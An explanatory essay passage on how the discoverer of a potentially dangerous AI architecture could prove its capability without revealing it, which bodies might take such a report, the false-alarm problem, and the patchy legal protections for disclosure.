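Cryptographers can sometimes prove that they have an attack without explaining it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete break is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. Sharing the code would reveal the method, but a finder could keep it secret by letting the checker choose a message and returning only the forged signature. A modest speed-up is much harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

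A discoverer with a working AI system could use the same approach by asking a safety researcher to set new problems and returning only the answers. The researcher would need to rule out that an existing model or a person had produced them, for example by having the system run on an offline computer with too little processing power for any known model to do as well. The test would show only that the system is capable. To judge whether it is dangerous, or how to make it safer, the researcher would probably need to see how it works.

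The discoverer can at least prove when they had the idea by writing it down, computing a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document) and giving the hash to somebody who records the date. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but if the discoverer later produces the document, anyone can check that it matches. This offers the same reward as Breit's promise to publish fission papers with their original dates. A confidant who claims to owe no secrecy because they already had the idea could also prove that they had it, with a hash dated before the conversation.

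### Who would take the report

No organisation appears to run a service for reporting undisclosed AI architectures. One LessWrong user suggested that MIRI provide a form or email address for people who think they have advanced AI and are worried about it, along with Cold War-style hotlines to the leading companies. Another user asked why the discoverer shouldn't go straight to trusted researchers, and was told that MIRI was easier to recognise as a responsible intermediary. MIRI has since prioritised policy, so it is less obviously suited to this.

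Existing bodies cover neighbouring problems:

- The Cryptography Incident Review Group deals with code-breaking. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* reports that its website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority.
- Government institutes in Britain and the United States test AI companies' models, including unreleased ones, but they need a model to test.
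- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement under which its members share information about threats and worrying capabilities. Its members are builders.
- Under SB 53, California takes reports of serious safety incidents, including from the public. An idea that nobody has built is not an incident.

A new body would receive many mistaken reports. Suppose it received 1,000 reports a year, of which one was real, and its reviewers recognised a real idea 90% of the time but wrongly passed 2% of the others. They would pass about 21 ideas, of which 20 would be false alarms. The body's files would also attract thieves. Its most useful service might be a confidential record of ideas that have already failed. The cryptographer Chris Peikert has asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. A similar record for architectures could show many discoverers that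 their ideas had already failed and didn't need to be kept secret.

Legal protection is patchy. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Independent discoverers of an architecture rarely need this protection because they are generally free to describe their own ideas. Employees face more risk because the design may belong to the company. SB 53 protects certain AI company staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but not those who tell a friend at a non-profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job after a disclosure he thought contained nothing secret.

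American patent law allows stricter secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant not to reveal the invention, with prison as a possible penalty. Szilard used a secret patent in Britain in much the same way. But an order binds only people who know about it, so it can't stop a builder from rediscovering the design. The application also gives defence agencies a full description of the design, which they may decide to build.
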